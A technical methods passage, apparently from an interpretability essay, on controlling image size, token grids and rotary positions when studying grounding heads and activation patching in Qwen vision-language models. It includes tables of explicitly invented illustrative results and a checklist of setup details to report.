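Failures after upscaling are more informative because the picture has lost almost no detail. Qwen3-VL-8B loses nearly a third of its correct answers after upscaling, which is the best behavioural reason to look for a changed mechanism in these models. This result doesn't show where the change occurs, because upscaling affects the encoder's features, the rotary offsets and the number of tokens on each object together.

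Written coordinates further narrow down the possible causes of an error, because they show its direction and size. Boxes that are all too large or too small by the same factor suggest a missed coordinate conversion. Answers that cluster at the same few points, regardless of the question, suggest that the model is defaulting to certain numbers. In Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, written coordinates could also test the earlier prediction that changed rotations in the backbone should cause mainly vertical errors.

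## How an interpretability study should control image size

Published analyses of Qwen models handle image size very differently, and some omit the settings needed to work out the token grid. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied which of several images Qwen2-VL attends to when only one contains the answer, in *Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis*. They set a minimum of 256 visual tokens per image and a maximum that ranged from 256 to 426, depending on how many images the question included. A large square photograph therefore gives a grid of between 16 by 16 and 20 by 20 tokens.

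Narrow limits suit their measure, which averages attention over all the tokens of an image. If two images receive the same total attention but one has 256 tokens and the other 400, the smaller one scores 56% higher, and under the default limits the gap could be much larger. But they chose the maximum to save memory, so questions with more images presumably have smaller grids. If so, comparing tasks with few images to tasks with many partly compares image sizes. Their comparison of InternVL2 models has a similar problem, because they capped the number of tiles at three to six for models up to 8 billion parameters and at one to six for larger ones. To map attention within an image, they switched to LLaVA-OneVision, which resizes every image to one size.

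*Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) tests a way to choose layers for locating objects without labelled boxes. It runs Qwen3-VL on images resized to 896 by 896 pixels and on images at their native size. Compared with applying an earlier method, ViCrop, over all layers, the new method had a higher AUROC in all 14 comparisons but was worse at pointing to the object in two. One of those two used 896-pixel images from COCO and the other used native-size images from V*Bench, so a study with only one of the size settings would have missed an exception.

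*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* describes its Qwen models' layers and heads, the benchmarks, the decoding and the masking procedure, but not the pixel limits. Qwen2.5-VL turns a 640 by 480 photograph into 391 tokens under the default limits or the suggested range, but only 54 under a maximum of 64 tokens. The study probably used about 391 for an image of that size, but this can't be confirmed from its description of the setup.

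### Three policies for image size

A researcher can give every image the same grid, keep each image's own size and adjust for it afterwards, or repeat the measurements at several sizes.

With one fixed grid, a token number refers to the same place in every image, which makes it easy to average attention maps and patch activations. However, the results only support claims about the model at that grid. Resizing images to fit the grid may also make them unnatural. For example, resizing a 640 by 480 photograph to 896 by 896 makes everything in it a third taller relative to its width, and multiplies the number of pixels by 2.6 without adding detail. Cropping the photograph to a square first avoids the stretching but may cut off the object.

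Keeping native sizes is more realistic and needs no extra runs. The researcher can adjust for size by fitting an equation for each head, such as

score = a + b × log(visual tokens) + c × log(object's share of the image) + error,

where b estimates how the head's score changes with the number of tokens when objects fill the same share of the image. The difficulty is that large and small images usually show different things. V*Bench has large photographs with tiny targets, while RefCOCO has small photographs with fairly large ones, so in a mixture of the two, b would absorb many differences between the collections. Within RefCOCO, there may be too little variation to estimate b at all, since a 640 by 480 photograph and a 480 by 640 one both give 391 tokens. This policy can support the claim that a head scores lower *on larger images*, but not that enlarging an image lowers its score.

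Repeating the measurement on the same photographs at several sizes can support that second claim, because the content stays the same. The 336-, 672- and 1,344-pixel copies together use 3,024 visual tokens per photograph, about five times as many as the 672-pixel copy alone. Even so, finding the heads with 200 examples would take less than eight minutes at the speed that *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* measured for its largest inputs. That speed depends on an attention implementation that recomputes only the rows needed for scoring. Storing the full attention tables took about twice as long and raised memory use to 35 gigabytes.

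For most studies, a reasonable compromise is to do the detailed causal work on one grid and then repeat the main result on a smaller and a larger one. A claim that a model has the same grounding heads at different sizes requires repeating the detailed causal work at each size.

### Separating detail, tokens and positions

Shrinking a photograph from 1,344 to 336 pixels simultaneously removes detail, reduces the number of tokens and narrows the position range. Resizing and padding can separate only some of these effects. Schild and de Melo, for instance, infer positional effects from how accuracy changes on different canvases, without changing the position numbers. A researcher with access to the model's code can change those numbers directly, because the backbone receives them separately from the visual tokens.

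The following design uses the running example on Qwen2.5-VL. The upscaled copy is the 336-pixel copy enlarged back to 1,344 pixels. Positions in the table are relative to the start of the image.

| Input | Detail | Token grid | Tokens on the object | Rows and columns of the picture | First text position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Full | 48 × 48 | 64 | 0 to 47 | 48 |
| Upscaled copy | Reduced | 48 × 48 | 64 | 0 to 47 | 48 |
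| Upscaled copy, compressed positions | Reduced | 48 × 48 | 64 | 0 to 11.75 | 12 |
| Small copy | Reduced | 12 × 12 | 4 | 0 to 11 | 12 |
| Small copy, stretched positions | Reduced | 12 × 12 | 4 | 0 to 44 | 48 |
| Small copy, later text | Reduced | 12 × 12 | 4 | 0 to 11 | 48 |
| Small copy on a 1,344-pixel canvas | Reduced | 48 × 48 | 4 | 0 to 11 | 48 |

To compress the positions, the researcher gives the token in row r and column c the position (s, s + r/4, s + c/4) and starts the text at s + 12. To stretch them, the researcher uses (s, s + 4r, s + 4c) and starts the text at s + 48. The total effect of shrinking the original then splits into three steps:

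original − small copy = (original − upscaled) + (upscaled − compressed) + (compressed − small copy).

Each term is a measurement, such as accuracy or a head's region mass. The first difference comes from detail and the second from the backbone's position range. The third comes from the number of tokens and anything the encoder does differently on a larger image, because changing positions in the backbone doesn't change the encoder's output.

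The small copy with stretched positions tests whether the effects of the steps are additive. If they are, stretching the positions should change the small copy's result about as much as compressing them changes the upscaled copy's, but in the opposite direction. If only one of these manipulations has an effect, either the position range matters more on one grid than on the other, or that manipulation is harmful in itself. The same check isn't possible for detail, because a 12 by 12 grid can't carry all the detail of the original.

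Starting the text later moves it 36 positions further from every visual token and changes nothing else. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did not test this shift. The padded copy and the small copy with later text have the same picture and text positions, so any difference between their results comes from the padded copy's 2,160 blank tokens. The researcher can then stop the backbone from attending to the blank tokens. If that restores the original result, dilution was probably responsible; if it doesn't, the blank area has probably changed the picture's features inside the encoder.

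Testing the effect of aspect ratio requires two more canvases. One is 336 pixels high and 1,344 wide, which gives 12 by 48 tokens, and the other is 672 pixels square, which gives 24 by 24. Both have 576 tokens, of which 144 come from the small copy and 432 are blank. If the text starts at s + 48 in both, the canvases differ only in shape and in the arrangement of the blank tokens. This isolates aspect ratio better than Schild and de Melo's comparison, in which the number of blank tokens also differed.

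### Inputs the model has never seen

Several of these manipulations produce inputs unlike those in training. *ResVision* says that visual tokens in a newer Qwen encoder have whole-number row and column coordinates, so these models were probably not trained on positions a quarter of a step apart. Stretched positions are whole numbers, but neighbouring tokens in an ordinary image are never four positions apart. Rounding the compressed positions down would avoid fractions, but each block of sixteen tokens would then share one position, which would remove the picture's fine layout.

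Multiplying positions by several factors, such as 0.95, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, helps to separate the effect of a narrower range from the effect of unfamiliar fractional positions. If results worsen steadily as the factor shrinks, the narrower range is a plausible cause. If most of the damage appears at 0.95, the fractional positions themselves are probably harmful.

Compressing only the width positions in Qwen2.5-VL is also a way to check the code. The model's width rotations are already tiny, so accuracy should barely change. If it collapses, the implementation probably contains a mistake.

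Padding and heavy upscaling are also unusual, although neither requires changing the model. Schild and de Melo's test of white areas doesn't settle whether such areas are harmful in themselves. Repeating the padding with grey or a blurred continuation of the picture would show whether the colour matters.

Small objects need a further control because token boundaries can split them differently at each size. One solution is to move the cropping window on the original by 0, 28, 56 and 84 pixels and average the results. These moves shift the original by whole tokens, so its alignment with the token boundaries stays the same, but they shift the 336-pixel copy by quarters of a token. *ResVision* also reports that counting gets worse when there are more objects than tokens. A photograph of 200 birds has more objects than the 144 tokens in the smallest grid, so a study of spatial mechanisms should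 leave such images out.

### Finding and masking heads at three sizes

A full test of grounding heads on Qwen2.5-VL-7B could use 900 photographs, each with a labelled object and at least 1,344 pixels on its shorter side. RefCOCO's photographs are too small. The researcher would crop each photograph to a square, resize that crop to make three copies of different sizes, and confirm that the processor returns grids of 12, 24 and 48 tokens a side. They would use 400 of the photographs to find the heads and the other 500 to test them.

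A study should first run its questions with a blank image to check whether the model needs the image to answer them. In a test that Kadir and Sonntag built from MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 85.0% of 40 questions correctly with a blank grey image and 82.5% with the real one. Accuracy on such questions could stay stable across image sizes because the model hardly needs the image. Asking for a bounding box reduces this risk, since the text seldom reveals where an object is.

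At each size, the researcher scores all 784 heads by region mass over equal areas of the picture and lists the top 20. To measure noise, they randomly divide the 400 photographs into two halves, make a list from each half at the same size, and count the heads that appear in both. Kadir and Sonntag repeated this division 200 times. Comparisons between sizes should also use different halves, for example the first half at 336 pixels and the second at 1,344. If both lists came from the same photographs, peculiarities of those photographs could increase the overlap in a way the noise measurement does not account for.

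The overlap between sizes a and b can then be expressed relative to the noise:

relative overlap = overlap(a, b) / √(overlap(a, a) × overlap(b, b)).

A value of 1 means that changing both the size and the photographs alters the list no more than changing the photographs alone.

The head lists published in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* give some idea of how much overlap to expect. In both Qwen models, 19 or 20 of the top 20 heads for RefCOCO are also on the lists for RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, two closely related benchmarks. The list for Toloka, a separate dataset with more varied phrases, includes 15 of them in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 18 in Qwen3-VL-8B. An overlap of 15 between two image sizes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B would therefore be about as large a change as switching from RefCOCO to Toloka.

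Rank correlation also measures how similarly the heads rank across sizes. It should include only heads that reach the top 100 at one or more sizes, since most others score near zero.

The researcher then masks each of the three lists at each of the three sizes, which gives a 3 by 3 table. The test also needs runs with no masking, with random heads from the same layers, and with the object greyed out. The last of these shows how far accuracy can fall when the model can't see the object at all, and allows a fairer comparison between sizes:

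share of possible loss = (accuracy before masking − accuracy after masking) / (accuracy before masking − accuracy with the object greyed out).

Kadir and Sonntag used a similar ceiling in one test. Greying out the relevant quarter of an image lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.716. Masking that quarter for the heads in their better lists produced 25% to 53% of that drop.

Researchers should also vary the number of heads they mask. Masking five heads lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by only seven points on RefCOCO, but on Toloka it lowered accuracy from 67.4% to 7.0%, even though the two lists of five shared four heads. With ten heads masked, accuracy collapsed on both. Researchers who masked only five could easily mistake a small difference between image sizes for the loss of a mechanism.

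### Reading an invented result

All the numbers in the next two tables are invented. They show how a researcher might interpret the test, not what Qwen2.5-VL would do.

| Sizes compared (invented data) | Shared heads, out of 20 | Relative overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 and 336 pixels | 18 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 672 and 672 | 19 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1,344 and 1,344 | 19 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
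| 336 and 672 | 17 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 672 and 1,344 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 336 and 1,344 | 12 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The lists from 336 and 672 pixels are nearly as similar as two lists from the same image size. The lists from 336 and 1,344 pixels clearly differ, although they still share twelve heads, far more than expected by chance.

| Size of test images (invented data) | No masking | Random heads | Heads found at 336 | Heads found at 672 | Heads found at 1,344 | Object greyed out |
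|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 pixels | 62% | 61% | 11% | 12% | 30% | 6% |
| 672 pixels | 84% | 83% | 13% | 10% | 16% | 6% |
| 1,344 pixels | 88% | 87% | 41% | 20% | 9% | 6% |

At every image size, masking the heads on any of the lists lowers accuracy far more than masking random heads, so heads found at one size remain important at the others. How important they are depends on the size, which is clearer when the drop is measured as a share of the accuracy the model could lose. Masking the heads found at 336 pixels lowers accuracy by 51 points on the smallest images and 47 on the largest, which is 91% of the possible loss on the smallest but 57% on the largest. The model can still locate many objects in the largest images without those heads, while masking the heads found at 1,344 pixels causes 96% of the possible loss there.

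With 500 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of at most about two points, so the gap between 41% and 9% is much too large to be noise, but the gap between 11% and 12% could easily be noise. These results would suggest that a core group of heads works at all three sizes and that some others matter mainly on large grids.

If the heads found on the original images differ from those found on the 336-pixel copies, the difference alone would not show whether grid size or detail caused it. The next step would be to upscale the copies to 1,344 pixels and find the heads again. If the new list resembles the one from the originals, the larger grid is responsible for the change. If it resembles the list from the small copies, detail is the more likely cause.

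Even with the same twelve shared heads, different masking results could lead to a different conclusion. If masking each of the three lists did equal damage at every image size, the heads that differed between them would probably be unimportant or interchangeable. If no list did much damage when masked at 1,344 pixels, the computation might be spread over more than 20 heads, and masking 40 would test that.

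Some objects in the smallest copies will be too blurred for the model to recognise. Repeating the analysis on only the photographs that the model gets right at all three sizes would remove most of this problem, but it would also select the easiest photographs. It is safer to report results for both the full set and this subset. Schild and de Melo recommend at least 75 correct and 75 incorrect examples for their stability measures, and fewer would be risky here too.

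The random lists take up most of the computing time. Running twenty random lists for each list and size, plus the other runs, would require 97,500 answers. At two seconds per answer, that would take about 54 hours on one graphics card. A researcher could save time by using 100 photographs for most random lists and all 500 only for the comparisons that matter.

### Patching between unequal grids

Activation patching is harder between images of different sizes, because the tokens of a 48 by 48 grid do not match those of a 12 by 12 grid one to one. Cui and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs of images with the same grid size, and no published study of these models appears to have patched visual tokens between grids of different sizes.

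Text tokens don't have this problem, because the last token of the prompt is one vector at any image size. A researcher can copy it from a run on a small image into a run on a large one. Rotary positions enter only when a layer computes its queries and keys, so the copied vector carries no rotation from its old position. Cached keys do carry a rotation and would need adjusting. Suppose the third square is black in the small image and blue in the large one. If copying the vector at layers 20 to 22 of Qwen2-VL-7B makes the model answer "blue", both sizes represent order in a compatible way at those layers. Trying neighbouring layers would show whether the same step happens earlier or later on the larger grid.

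One option for visual tokens is to match regions. Each token of the small image covers the same part of the picture as a 4 by 4 block in the large one, so the researcher copies its vector into all sixteen places. The large image would normally have sixteen different vectors there, each describing a small part of the object, so a patch might fail only because sixteen identical vectors are unusual input for the model. Matching also becomes inexact when one grid is not a multiple of the other, as with 12 and 35 tokens a side.

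With pooling, which goes in the other direction, the researcher averages the vectors in each 4 by 4 block of the large image and inserts the result into the small one. Averaging preserves whatever the sixteen vectors have in common, perhaps including the object's place in a row. It shrinks the differences between them, to a quarter of their size if they are independent, so information about edges and texture may disappear. Cui and colleagues pooled the tokens inside each object's box when they trained probes on COCO photographs of various sizes. Those probes could read out left and right, but a vector can be good enough for a probe and still be a poor replacement for a real token.

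A researcher can also transfer a direction instead of whole vectors, which requires no matching. They train a left-right probe on small images and add its direction to every visual token of a large one. If this changes the answer much more than adding random directions does, the two sizes share that direction. The test does not cover spatial information that the probe did not capture.

The simplest option is to use equal grids within each experiment. The researcher patches activations from small images into other small images and from large images into other large ones, widening the patched region in proportion to the objects, and then compares the layers at which patching changes the answer. This shows whether the same layers matter at both sizes, but not whether the vectors are interchangeable between sizes.

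Patching results also need a noise baseline. Cui and colleagues compared estimates of the patching effect from 50 and 100 image pairs at one size. They measured the effect as the difference in probability between the patched-in answer and the original answer at the most effective layer. When they patched object tokens in Qwen2-VL-7B, the effect changed by a median of 0.044 and by as much as 0.19. When they patched strips, it changed by at most 0.041. A change of 0.1 between two image sizes would therefore be within the noise for object patching but worth investigating for strips.

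### What to report

An image's size in pixels is not enough to reconstruct what a model received. *VTCBench* (2025) lists 1,024 visual tokens for an 896 by 896 image in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL. Token counts calculated from a formula can also be wrong. *CARES* (2025) estimates that Qwen2.5-VL uses 5,476 visual tokens for a 2,048-pixel square and 21,609 for a 4,096-pixel one. The released preprocessing code would give 5,329 and 16,384, because it rounds the image's dimensions and applies a default maximum.

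Text length matters too. *CARES* calculates that in a prompt with 100 text tokens, visual tokens make up 59% of the total at 336 pixels and 85% at 672. The same calculation gives 96% at 1,344.

Cui and colleagues set a good example with a table that lists the token grid, pixels per token, tokens per object, object spacing and patch width for each model. A study of image size should report:

- the exact model, the processor configuration and the minimum and maximum number of pixels
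- the size of the image files and the token grids that the processor returned, with their range if they vary
- the method of resizing, cropping or padding, including the position of the picture on any canvas
- the number of tokens on the object and the number of text tokens
- any changes to position numbers, including where the text starts
- accuracy without any intervention at each size, and the variation between repeated measurements at one size
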